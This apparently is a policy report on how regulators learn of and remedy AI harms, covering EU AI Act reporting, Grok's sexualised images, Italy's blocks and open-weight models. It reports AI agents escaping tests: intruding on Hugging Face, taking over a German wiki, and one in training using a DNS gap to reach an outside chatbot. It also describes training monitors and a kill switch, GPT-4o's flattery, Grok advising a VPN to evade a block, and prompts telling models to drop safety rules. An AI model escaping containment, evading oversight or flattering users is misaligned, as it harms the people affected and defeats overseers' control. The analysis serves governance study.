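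Even the number of reports OpenAI filed is uncertain. In the wiki case, its agents exchanged messages on the site for two months, writing about 18,000 posts. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, citing Reuters, says that on September 7 or shortly before, a Commission spokesperson confirmed OpenAI had filed a report but wouldn't say when. Eleven days later, Euractiv wrote that OpenAI had not reported the incident. A public register listing only the company's name, the date and the type of incident would settle the matter.

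### Models still in the laboratory

Lawyers disagree about whether OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face intrusion. Article 2(8) of the AI Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and Article 55 applies to providers of models already on the market. Küsters concludes that the case probably falls outside the reporting rules because the model was unreleased and the test was internal. The same problem would keep coming up, since companies run their most demanding tests before release.

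Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Act required a report in this case but may not in future ones. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents smaller technology companies, points out that GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, was already on sale in Europe, which is one reason to think the Act applies. However, OpenAI says the model chiefly responsible was a research model it never released. If only that model had been involved, the argument for a duty to report would be considerably weaker.

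The Commission told Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, that developers of advanced models must manage systemic risks from the start of the main training run until they retire the model. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher whom Soares interviewed, sees no consensus on this, because the Act is product legislation built around placing things on the market. The Commission's reading works well for a model that the company later sells, since the duties can then reach back to its development, but it is much harder to apply to a research model that never reaches customers.

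According to Stanciuc, people familiar with the matter think the incidents could also count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. That would let the Commission act even if it lost the argument about reporting, although lawyers have questioned this reading too.

It is also unclear whether the harm was serious enough to meet the Act's definition. Fischer and Presta note that the Hugging Face intrusion arguably caused none of the four kinds of harm it lists. The Commission's guidelines count cybersecurity breaches but aren't binding. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the Code, which sets a five-day deadline for reporting such breaches, so this uncertainty matters more for developers that haven't signed. The wiki takeover is even harder to classify, because nobody has shown that it did measurable damage.

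In the United States, no federal law clearly requires companies to report when a model breaks out of a test, and no known case clearly meets the state definition. The Hugging Face intrusion, for example, involved a loss of control but no death or injury. In September, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord committing them to four layers of controls and audits.

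Küsters suggests that the Commission could close the European gap through the Code or new guidance on how to report serious incidents from pre-release tests. Aviation offers a precedent, because independent investigators examine accidents on test flights as well as commercial ones.

### Testing the rules against known incidents

Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026), in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, looked for signs of official reporting in 480 known AI failures. They started with the 1,365 records in the AI Incident Database, kept relevant ones from 2020 to 2026, and removed cases of deliberate misuse, misinformation, scams and copyright disputes. They then used software to search the news reports and other data on each case for evidence of nine duties, drawn from the AI Act, the EU's data protection law and a voluntary US framework.

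Companies' own monitoring found 24 of the 480 incidents, and journalists, users, researchers, regulators and courts found the other 456. In 77.1% of all the incidents, there was no evidence of the monitoring that the EU AI Act calls for after release. Among those serious enough to fall under the Act's Article 73, 82.9% showed no evidence of an incident report.

The first two figures are weak evidence of how well the rules will work. Article 73 hasn't taken effect yet, so no company has broken it, and some of the incidents happened before the EU adopted the Act in 2024. A confidential report to an authority also wouldn't appear in the news, so the study in effect measured how often the public record mentions reporting rather than how often companies report.

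Mumtaz and colleagues also found at least partial compliance with the monitoring duty in 87.5% of the internally detected incidents, compared with 5.3% of the others. But one of their criteria for compliance was how the incident was discovered, so a large difference was almost inevitable. They acknowledge that the internal group is small and that better-run companies may be better at monitoring.

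The finding that outsiders discovered 95% of the incidents is more useful and fits what happened with RubyGems and the German wiki. The figure is probably still too high for AI failures in general, because a fault that a company finds and fixes quietly rarely reaches a public database.

### Harm from everyday use

A failed test happens at one company, on a known date, with a known version of the model and usually a full log. Harm to consumers has none of these features, which makes it harder to detect. For example, a chatbot update might lead more users to suicide. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users in April 2025. At the world average of roughly nine suicides per 100,000 people a year, about 865 people in a group that size would die by suicide in an ordinary week. If the update caused 50 more deaths that week, the total would rise by 6%. Chance alone can move the weekly figure by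 about 60 in either direction, so even an official with a complete count might not notice the increase. In practice, no authority would have that count, and each family would know of only one death.

Such harm can also take months to develop. Someone may exchange thousands of messages with a chatbot before a crisis, and the company may change the model several times in that period while keeping the same product name. By the time a relative finds the conversations or a lawyer files a claim, the company may have withdrawn the version involved and, depending on the contract, deleted the logs.

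Tracing a death to a model is even harder. The person may already have been ill or used several chatbots. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident includes indirect causes, but someone still has to connect the death to the model. The company holds much of the evidence and, if it expects a lawsuit, has a reason to doubt the connection. A legal claim naming the model would presumably alert the developer to the model's possible role and start the Code of Practice's ten-day reporting period, but long after the death.

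Counting press reports doesn't solve this. Mengesha and colleagues explain that the number of recorded incidents combines three things:

recorded incidents = amount of use × harm per use × share of harm that gets recorded

Suppose the number of recorded incidents triples while use doubles. Harm per use rose by 50% if the share of incidents recorded stayed the same, but it didn't rise if journalists became one and a half times as likely to cover each incident.

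They tried their method on conversations in which American users sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm and a chatbot encouraged or failed to discourage them. The AI Incident Database had two matching records for 2024 and 12 for 2025. The two earlier records described two people, but the 12 later ones represented between 10,014 and 110,025 cases, because some described large groups, including one based on an OpenAI statement about its users. A company's decision to publish a statistic can therefore change the apparent scale of a problem a thousandfold or more.

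Mengesha and colleagues recommend estimating use and harm separately, then asking whether each is rising or falling. They would give no estimate where the evidence leaves a range of more than a factor of 100. News-based databases favour sudden, dramatic events covered in English, so a slow harm covered only in another language could go uncounted for years. Developers have far better figures on use than any outsider, and a regulator that obtained them could at least tell whether complaints had grown faster than the number of users.

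### Faults during training

A fault during training leaves much better evidence than one after deployment. The developer has the data, the settings and usually saved copies of the weights from several stages, so its engineers can often find when the problem began and rerun part of the training. But normally no customer has used the model yet, so there is no victim to complain, and most reporting duties don't apply because they depend on harm.

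A regulator would therefore learn of such a fault only if the developer or a whistleblower disclosed it. In California, the fault might also appear in the summaries of internal risk assessments that large developers send the state. The changes to GPT-4o's training that made it flatter users became public only after the update had reached customers.

Officials learned of the 2026 incidents because models under test affected other people's computers. If OpenAI's models had misbehaved entirely within its own network, the AI Office would probably have had nothing to ask about. OpenAI says in its technical report that the safeguards on its public products would have flagged the Hugging Face activity as unsafe, which, if true, means the company was monitoring its customers' use of AI more closely than its own.

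## Ordering a change, a restriction or a withdrawal

A developer can change a hosted model within hours, because every user gets it from servers that the developer or its hosts control. When a regulator learns that a model is causing harm, it has the harder job of choosing an order that fits the fault, issuing it in time and finding out whether the company obeyed.

### Remedies from mildest to strongest

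The speeds in the table come mostly from the GPT-4o, Claude and Fable 5 cases described earlier.

| Remedy | Speed | Can a regulator check it? | Cost to users |
|---|---|---|---|
| New system prompt or filter | Hours for a prompt; days or weeks for a filter | Partly, with many test requests | The product refuses some harmless requests |
| Feature switched off | Hours | Yes, by trying every way of reaching it | Harmless uses of the feature stop too |
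| Region or age group excluded | Hours for a region; longer for age checks | Partly, since people can disguise location and age | Everyone in the group loses access |
| Return to an earlier version | About a day | Only with attestation or saved answers from that version | Improvements disappear and old faults may return |
| Retraining | Days to months | By testing behaviour | A wait, and possibly new faults |
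| Withdrawal | Hours on the developer's own servers | Yes for public access; hardly for internal use | Products built on the model stop working |

OpenAI changed ChatGPT's system prompt on the same Sunday its staff recognised the flattery problem. Anthropic had a new classifier ready for Fable 5 within 18 days of the US government's order in June 2026. A regulator can test either kind of change from an ordinary account. But even after 300 blocked requests in a row, up to 1% of similar requests might still get through, and users will try wordings that the tester didn't think of.

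An order to switch off a feature is easier to check, since one working example proves that the company hasn't complied. But the inspector has to try the app, the website and the API separately.

A company can return to an earlier version only if it has kept the old weights, instructions and filters. Retraining can be quick compared with the original training run. A typical fine-tune of the 400-billion-weight example model would take at most 16 hours on its 16,000 chips. Preparing the data and testing the result take longer. Retraining can also introduce a new fault, as it did when GPT-4o became sycophantic. A regulator would probably do better to specify the tests the new model must pass than to tell engineers how to train it.

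Withdrawal disrupts businesses more than a change or a restriction does. Anthropic normally gives customers at least 60 days' notice before it retires a model, so that they can test a replacement. Users of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 got no such notice after the June order. When OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, so many individual users complained that the company restored it for paying customers within days.

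### What the EU can order

Article 93 of the AI Act gives the European Commission its strongest powers over general-purpose models. The Commission can require a developer to meet its legal duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can demand risk reduction only after an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk in the EU. These measures are formally "requests", but a developer that ignores one risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. Christoph calculates that this would be more than €9 billion for Google's parent company, Alphabet.

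The Act takes the words "withdrawal" and "recall" from product law. Withdrawal stops a product from reaching new customers, while recall gets it back from existing ones or disables it. For a hosted model, both mean turning off access. A recall of published weights would work only if everyone who had downloaded them deleted their copies.

A developer may avoid an order by promising changes. The Commission can make promises about a systemic risk legally binding and declare that it sees no grounds for further action. Christoph compares this to EU competition cases in which companies settle without a finding that they broke the law. This process could produce a fix in weeks instead of years if the promise is specific enough to test. The Commission could enforce a promise to "block 99% of requests in this test set by March 1", but could hardly enforce one to "strengthen our safeguards".

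The European Commission can reopen a closed case under its implementing regulation of July 2026 if a company breaks its commitments, the measures don't work, the company gave incomplete or misleading information, or the risks change significantly. The last ground is useful for deployed models because a new tool or a larger inference budget could invalidate the reasoning behind a settlement.

Fines are slow because the Commission must first send its preliminary findings and give the developer at least 21 days to reply. In emergencies, Article 5(3) of the regulation allows the Commission to order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings. There must be an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and evidence that on its face points to an infringement. The article names only one measure, keeping a model off the market, but introduces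 it with "including", so the Commission could presumably order something milder, such as switching off a feature.

A developer might challenge that power in court. The regulation rests on two provisions of the AI Act that let the Commission set procedures for evaluations and fines, and the Act's articles on general-purpose models don't mention interim measures. A judge could decide that the Commission had given itself a new power in rules that were supposed to be procedural.

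### Faults outside the weights

Article 93 is about models, but many faults in deployed products come from the system prompt, the filters or the tools. Suppose ChatGPT's age filter fails and children start seeing adult content. Withdrawing the model would stop this, but thousands of businesses that use the same model through the API, with their own filters, would lose it too. An order about the system could require OpenAI to repair the filter and block the affected accounts until the repair is done.

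The original AI Act let the AI Office supervise an AI system if the same company had developed both the system and its underlying model. The amendment in force since July 27, 2026 made the office the only supervisor in such cases. Christoph, writing while the amendment was still a proposal, notes that it also covers AI systems in very large online platforms. National authorities still supervise AI in products that have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices, and AI used by police, border agencies, courts and financial institutions.

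ChatGPT therefore comes under the AI Office, whereas an airline's chatbot built on OpenAI's API generally comes under a national authority, because the airline made the system. If a filter that OpenAI supplies to both chatbots failed, two regulators might have to deal with the same fault.

The AI Office can also enforce only the duties the Act places on systems, and few of these apply to an ordinary chatbot. Its provider must, for instance, make clear that people are talking to a machine and must not offer any of the practices the Act bans. Until December 2026, none of those bans specifically addressed sexual images of real people, so it was doubtful whether a weak image filter broke the Act.

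### Grok's sexualised images

Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company xAI (now part of SpaceX), is built into his social network X. In December 2025 it gained image features that let X users alter photos of real people. Users soon found that it would undress women and children in photos on request.

Officials could see the misuse without asking for logs, because Grok posted many of the images as public replies on X. This is unusual for misuse of a chatbot. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) gives the figure for children as a minimum, but the group extrapolated it from about 100 images in a sample of 20,000. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly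 19,000 to 28,000.

| Authority | Action in January 2026 |
|---|---|
| India's IT ministry | Gave X 72 hours to act and report back |
| Indonesia and Malaysia | Blocked Grok |
| Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator | Opened an investigation |
| California's attorney general | Opened an investigation, then sent a cease-and-desist letter |
| European Commission | Ordered X to keep its documents about Grok, then opened an investigation |

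Only the two blocks directly stopped anyone from using Grok, and they were incomplete. The Grok account on X kept answering, and it told one user that a VPN could easily get around Malaysia's block. Both countries restored access within about three weeks, after X promised more safeguards. Ofcom's investigation posed a larger threat, a fine of up to 10% of worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). The Commission's order to keep documents preserved evidence that X might otherwise have deleted, but it didn't change the product.

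X made its first change on January 9, when it began letting only paying subscribers request images in replies. People could still make images for free in Grok's separate app and website. On January 14, X announced that it would stop all users, including subscribers, from editing photos of real people to put them in revealing clothes. It also said it would block users from generating such images in places where they are illegal.

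The company says it tightened its protections promptly (Rankin, 2026, *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*), but Dupré (2026, *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations*) writes that it took weeks to get the situation under control. The dates fit Dupré's account better, since nearly three weeks passed between the launch of the editing feature in late December and the broader restriction.

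The January restriction didn't fully hold either. Reuters journalists tested Grok with photos of themselves and colleagues, and told it that the people shown didn't consent. Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 requests (82%) in mid-January and for 29 of 43 (67%) near the end of the month, a drop that could be chance. In June, International Business Times UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) described an investigation that found explicit AI-generated content still on the platform. A filter on new requests doesn't remove existing images, so a regulator would need to order their removal as well.

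Three million images in 11 days is about 270,000 a day, so even a filter that stopped 99% of them would have let through about 2,700 a day. Regulators also face a legal obstacle in testing for the worst category, sexual images of children, because in most countries a tester who succeeds in producing one has committed a crime. The UK government proposed an exemption for authorised testers in November 2025. Without an exemption, a regulator has to rely on tests with adult subjects, complaints and the company's own records.

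Those records may be poor. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires very large platforms to assess the risks of their services every year, but X's reports would have been little use as an early warning. Vergnolle found that none of its three reports assessed Grok, and that X rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". She also cites internal documents that put Grok's safety team at two or three people for most of 2025.

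As of December 3, 2026, more than ten months after the Commission opened its DSA investigation, Vergnolle still described the outcome as pending. The threat of a fine may have influenced X in January, but the investigation had not yet produced a remedy. In the United States, Virginia and Oregon sued several Musk companies on November 23 under consumer protection laws. Virginia alleges that the companies removed standard safeguards to attract users and that weak protection was "not a failure but a feature". The companies have condemned such images and blame "bad actors" who misused the tool. Three teenagers in Tennessee have also sued.

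### The nudification ban

The EU's ban on "nudification" systems began to apply on December 2, 2026. It forbids companies to offer AI systems made to produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. It also forbids offering systems without reasonable safety measures to prevent such output. This second rule is the relevant one for Grok, because Grok is a general chatbot. The maximum fine for a banned practice is 7% of worldwide turnover or €35 million, more than twice the maximum for breaches by model developers.

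Grok's developer makes both the model and the chatbot, so under the July amendment the AI Office appears to be the supervisor. If the events of January happened again, the office would have a specific rule to enforce and could apply its order to the image tool while the underlying model stayed on the market.

Vergnolle questions whether Europe needed another rule when it had not yet enforced the DSA. She has a point, since a new ban doesn't shorten an investigation. But the ban applies to anyone who supplies the image tool, including a small company with no social network. The DSA applies to X because X is a very large platform, and Vergnolle had to analyse corporate structure to argue that X's duties cover all three versions of Grok. Disputes over the ban will probably concern the word "reasonable", since nobody can build a filter that never fails.

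### Italy's orders against ChatGPT and DeepSeek

Blocking a service across a whole country is a crude remedy, and Italy has tried it with both a cooperative company and an uncooperative one. In March 2023 the Italian data protection authority, the Garante, issued an order against ChatGPT because it believed that OpenAI had no legal basis for training on personal data, gave users too little information and didn't check their ages. OpenAI responded by blocking Italian users itself.

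ChatGPT returned on April 28, after OpenAI added a clearer privacy notice, a form for objecting to the use of personal data in training, and a question about age at sign-up. The Garante could check all three changes by opening an account. The complaint about data already used in training was much harder to remedy, because nobody can simply delete one person's data from a trained model's weights.

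Many Italians got around the block. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky studied more than 8,000 professional programmers on the code-sharing site GitHub, in Italy and other European countries. Output in Italy fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered, while the use of tools for bypassing blocks rose. So the order immediately disrupted even people whose work raised none of the Garante's concerns, and after a few days it probably excluded mainly those who didn't know how to use a VPN.

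In December 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million over the same matters. A court in Rome suspended the fine in March 2025 and annulled it a year later. By then the changes to ChatGPT had been in place for almost three years. A regulator can get quick improvements from a company that wants to keep its customers, even if a court later annuls the penalty.

When the Garante asked DeepSeek in January 2025 what personal data it collected and where it stored them, the company replied that it didn't operate in Italy and that European law didn't apply to it. On January 30 the Garante ordered it to stop processing Italians' data. The app had already disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores, but people who had installed it could still use it, and at least some users could still reach the website.

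The block clearly didn't end DeepSeek's business with Italians. In June 2025, Italy's competition authority opened a case about whether DeepSeek warned users clearly enough that its answers could be false. It closed the case around the end of the year after DeepSeek promised better warnings, including in Italian. The competition authority negotiated these warnings even though another Italian authority had told DeepSeek to stop handling Italians' data.

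The two cases differed mainly in the company's willingness to comply with the order. App stores can help enforce an order against a company that refuses, because Apple and Google have European businesses to protect, but they control only one way to reach a chatbot.

### Halting a training run

During training, the equivalent of withdrawing a model is pausing work on it, as OpenAI did in September 2026. On September 20, an agent in training that was working on a search task used a gap in the system that translates internet addresses to send a question to an outside chatbot. Monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the job ran for about two and a half hours before staff stopped it, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026). OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1 and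 added blocks at two independent layers.

Ordinary users noticed nothing, because ChatGPT and the public API kept running. OpenAI also decided not to restart the affected run and to begin a new one with more measures to keep the model to its task. Withdrawing a deployed model would have interrupted the work of millions of people, whereas the developer bore almost all the burden of this pause.

That cost can be large. OpenAI had already stopped some reinforcement learning for two weeks in the summer, after its models broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports "great cost and delays" to research from the new security requirements, and estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computation being monitored. OpenAI also expects staff to pause an activity if they can't rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes of a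 top-priority alert. The September job ran for about five times that 30-minute limit.

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a faster switch the company has since built, a central system that halts a research model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop the job. Each job needs permission to keep using the model, and the delay arises because the servers briefly store earlier permissions. If the control system fails, frontier research models stop too. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署AI“控制室* (2026) reports that public services run on a more centralised system, which OpenAI says it can already take offline. In September, though, monitoring raised the alarm quickly and people took most of the two and a half hours to act, so a 35-second switch would have helped only if someone had decided to use it sooner.

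OpenAI made every decision about the pause. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which the company published in November, sets out the safeguards it applies from training to release. An internal safety advisory group can review decisions at each stage, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them, according to 日本時事新聞. OpenAI also set its own condition for restarting, saying it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (quoted in Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). It announced the restart on October 23, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. The company later said the pause had ended three weeks before that announcement.

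No regulator had a clear power to order any of this. The Commission might try to use Article 93 or an interim measure, but lawyers dispute whether the Act covers models still in development, and the interim measure the regulation names concerns sales. California and New York require reports and can seek penalties, but neither state's law provides for an order to stop training. The federal order against Anthropic in June restricted who could access two finished models. A similar order barring foreign employees from accessing a model in training could slow a company considerably, but it wouldn't stop the training run.

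The Commission's position would be stronger if the question were whether to release a model. In late September OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which its head of safety systems said "didn't quite meet the bar". Beaumont reports that the model had become more persistent at completing tasks and that OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour. If OpenAI had released it, an interim measure could in principle have kept the model out of the EU, but the Commission would have needed evidence of an infringement, and to find any it would have needed OpenAI's test results.

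An order to stop training would be easier to check in some ways than a filter, because an inspector or the host could see a run on 16,000 chips stop. But OpenAI paused only its most capable models, and the same data centre could have kept training smaller ones or serving customers. To confirm that the right job had stopped, the inspector would need records from a system like Control Room as well as electricity meter readings.

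Some US lawmakers want AI "kill switches", according to *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026). OpenAI supports some outside control. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, and its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for government action to help pace development. If a law required such documentation, a regulator could hold up a run until the documents were satisfactory. The regulator would need staff who could judge them quickly, because 16,000 idle chips at $2 per chip-hour cost about $770,000 a day.

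## Supervising models that run outside the developer's servers

OpenAI could withdraw the flattering version of GPT-4o in 2025 and stop its training run in September 2026 because it controlled the machines both models ran on. A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up that control. Anyone can download the weights, run the model on their own hardware and share copies, and the developer may never find out.

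Phones and laptops are a partial exception. Since 2024, Apple has built a model with about 3 billion weights into its newer devices. The model answers some requests without contacting a server. Apple doesn't see those requests, but it chooses the model and can replace it with a software update.

### What a regulator can still do

| Task | Weights that anyone can download | Model built into a phone or laptop |
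|---|---|---|
| Establish which model is running | Compare the file with the published one, if the user grants access | Check the device's software version |
| Test the model | Download it and test it freely | Buy the device and test it |
| Decide who may use it | Only before the weights are public | Through the device's age and account settings |
| See what people use it for | Almost nothing, apart from servers left open to the internet | Only what the device reports to its maker |
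| Learn of harm | From victims, police and researchers | From the same people and the maker's complaints desk |
| Order a change | A new version, which users can ignore | A software update, which reaches most devices that are online |

A downloaded model runs without the developer's account checks, central logs and classifiers. Its trained refusals come with the weights, but retraining can remove them. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) estimates that removing the safeguards from one recent model by the Chinese company Zhipu would cost a few thousand dollars in computing. By comparison, the example training run described earlier would cost about $50 million.

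Ansari points out that controls on a hosting platform can keep working after such retraining. A company that serves an open-weight model to customers can still check accounts, filter requests and keep logs, and a law can require it to. However, Ansari's ratings of these tools don't cover models that people run on their own hardware.

Regulators can also supervise businesses that use a downloaded model. A bank that assesses loan applicants with one will have at least the same duties under the EU's high-risk rules as a bank that uses an API. The bank with the downloaded model may even be easier to inspect, because all the logs are in one place.

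Access to the weights also makes a model much easier to test. Moonshot, a company in Beijing, launched its Kimi K3 model on July 16, 2026 and planned to publish the weights by July 27. The British and American testing institutes examined the model's hacking skills before that date, in the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They ran only some of their tests because of how Moonshot was hosting the model, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. Once the weights were public, any laboratory with enough chips could run the rest on its own machines.

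The results also stay valid for longer, because a published file doesn't change. A regulator can't tell from the weights what data went into training, so it still needs the developer's documents.

### How many copies are running

Nobody knows how many people run open-weight models. Meta said in March 2025 that its Llama models had passed a billion downloads, but download counts are a poor measure of use because an automated system may download the same file each time it starts, and a company can download a model once and serve millions of customers with it.

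Internet scans find some of the running copies. Ollama, free software for running models on one's own machine, normally accepts requests only from the computer it is on, but changing a single setting opens it to the whole internet. In January 2026, the security researchers at SentinelLABS and Censys, a company that maps devices on the internet, published a count of Ollama servers open to the internet. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* reports 7.23 million sightings of 175,108 servers in 130 countries over 293 days.

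Far fewer servers were online at any one time, since the sightings averaged about 25,000 a day. More than a third of the servers appeared only once, and about 23,000 accounted for three-quarters of all sightings. An earlier count, Censys' *Ollama Drama*, found 10,600 servers. More than a quarter of them weren't on Ollama's usual port, so a regulator who scanned only that port would have missed them.

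A scan like this can't detect anyone who left Ollama on its default setting, presumably the large majority of users. It also covers just one of many programs for running models. The figure of 175,108 is therefore best read as a count of people who made Ollama reachable from the internet, many of them probably by accident.

The researchers could still learn a lot about these servers. Nearly half advertised that their models could use tools. At least 201 had system prompts instructing the model to drop its safety rules, and the true number is probably higher because the scan could read only some of the prompts. A stranger can use an open server for free, and if the server is in someone's home, the traffic appears to come from an ordinary household.

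Tracing the owners was harder. The researchers couldn't classify the network behind 16% to 19% of the entries, depending on the method. About a third of the servers were on machines run by the largest cloud companies, which can shut down a customer's server. Another third were on home and telecom networks, where an authority would usually have to find each owner and ask them to shut the server down.

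Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen2 and Google's Gemma 2 were the top three model families, in that order, on every measure in the study. No one controls all the servers, but a few developers decide which models most of them can run.

### What ordinary computers can run

Memory is the main limit on running models at home. A model with 14 billion weights takes up 7 gigabytes at 4 bits per weight, which fits on a good laptop. Ollama users mostly work within that limit. In the scan, 72% of the compressed formats used 4 bits, and the most common size was 8 to 14 billion weights. The research group Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that the best models for a single top gaming card were as good as the most advanced models of six to twelve months earlier.

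Most people still can't run the largest open-weight models at home. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, which take up 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits, so it would need 18 H100 chips just to hold them. But renting three servers with eight chips each would cost only $48 an hour, at $2 per chip-hour. The cloud company would know who was paying, but not necessarily which model they were running. The 24 chips are also far fewer than the roughly 750 that trigger the American chip rule.

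The UK's AI Security Institute also estimates that open-weight models trail closed ones by only four to seven months, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The gap varies by skill. In the institutes' test of exploiting flaws in Google's Chrome browser, the leading American models averaged 76% and Kimi K3 scored 32%. K3 did not reach the hardest stage, running code of its choice, in any of the 41 tasks, while the best models in the comparison reached it in about 20.

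That gap may have narrowed quickly. In September, an unnamed American developer reported that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, which was considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The House Homeland Security Committee relays this finding and concludes that the US can no longer safely assume it has a six-month lead in cybersecurity. The developer competes with Zhipu, but NIST, the US standards agency, also called the model the most capable open-weight release to date for cyber tasks.

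If downloadable models lag closed ones by about five months, restricting a closed model such as Mythos gives defenders roughly that long to fix the vulnerabilities it can find before anyone can download a similar model.

### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot tried to limit this problem before releasing its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. It made the model available in its own apps and API in late October 2026 and released the weights on November 4. During development, Moonshot noticed that the model was getting steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), the company traced the improvement to security material in the general training data and security tasks in the reinforcement learning. It removed both and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

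It then measured the effect by testing the model on recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel, with the usual protections switched on. The model received the source code, a short hint and the compiled program, and had three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choice. Constantin's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) gives the scores.

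| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the removal | 90.5% |

Without the removal, the score would have risen 57.2 points from one version to the next. The removal reduced that gain by 9.5 points, about a sixth, so most of the new hacking ability seems to come from general programming skill. A developer presumably couldn't remove much more of it without making the model worse at the work customers want.

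More attempts could also make up the difference. If every task were equally hard, a score of 81% in three attempts would imply about 42% per attempt by the formula given earlier. Five attempts would then raise the released model's score to about 94%, higher than the unfiltered version's score in three. Real tasks vary in difficulty, so extra attempts would help less, but someone running the model on rented chips can afford many.

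Someone could also train the missing material back in, though this seems harder than undoing trained refusals. In 2025, researchers at the non-profit EleutherAI and the UK's institute filtered text about biological threats out of small models' training data, and the models still resisted relearning it after further training on 300 million tokens of such text. But those researchers filtered the data from the start, whereas Moonshot built K3.1 Pro on the same base as K3 and filtered only the data for later stages of training, so the missing material may be easier to restore.

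Moonshot defends the release by comparing the model with what is already available. Baptista's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) quotes its aim of not publishing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", and the company says K3.1 Pro is behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. By that standard the removal made some difference, since the unfiltered version would have beaten DeepSeek's open model on the test and the released one doesn't. But the standard loosens each time closed models improve, so Moonshot can publish something more dangerous and still meet it.

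Even so, regulators need this kind of comparison with and without a safeguard, because it shows what the safeguard achieved while the developer could still change its mind. Since November 4, Moonshot has been able to publish a safer version but not withdraw the existing one. An authority that wanted a lower score would have had to act during training or in the roughly 12 days between the model's launch on Moonshot's own service and the publication of its weights.

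No authority seems to have had clear power to make Moonshot wait, though China may be acquiring it. In October, its government proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malware and restricting exports of tools that find vulnerabilities. The final wording would probably determine whether the rules cover the weights of a general model like Kimi.

### What EU law asks of open models

The EU requires less of developers who publish their models, provided the models don't pose systemic risk. Article 53(2) of the AI Act, reproduced in myctrl.tools' *Article 53.2*, frees them from preparing technical documentation for the AI Office and information for businesses that build on the model. Developers outside the EU also don't have to appoint a representative there, according to BDO's *Navigating the AI Act*. All these developers must still follow copyright law and publish a summary of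 the training content.

The exemption is meant to encourage research and innovation, but it can leave deployers without information they need. The Commission's guidelines, in the copy published by PPC Land (2025), say that businesses need a good understanding of a model to build it into products and to meet their own duties under the Act. A hospital that adapts an exempt model may have to work out for itself what a closed model's developer would have been required to tell it.

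To qualify for the open-source exemption, a developer must release the weights under a licence that lets people use, modify and redistribute the model, and must also publish information about its architecture and use. Slaughter and May's *What do the open source exemptions for GPAI models mean for you* notes that a licence fails if it allows only non-commercial use, or if it requires a further licence above a certain number of active users. Kimi K3's weights came with a restrictive licence, as *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* reported, so its developer, Moonshot, may not qualify.

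A separate exemption covers complete AI systems under a free and open-source licence. *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* (Linux Foundation Europe, 2025) lists it as one of four exemptions. The exemption doesn't apply to high-risk uses or banned practices, or where the Act requires a system to disclose that it is AI.

Models with systemic risk get no exemption, so their developers must notify the European Commission and manage the risks even if they publish the weights. Kimi K3 could easily be in this group. If Moonshot trained it on 15 trillion tokens, the training would have exceeded the EU's computing threshold even if the model used only 4% of its weights for each token.

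These duties are hard to carry out once the weights are public. A developer can't monitor requests that run on other people's machines, and an order to recall the model would achieve little. The Commission can fine a developer with business in Europe, but some Chinese companies might reject its authority, as DeepSeek did with Italy's.

### The House report on Chinese models

On November 20, 2026, two Republican committee chairs in the US House of Representatives, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. The investigation began in April with letters to companies, according to the House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026). The investigators obtained documents from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor.

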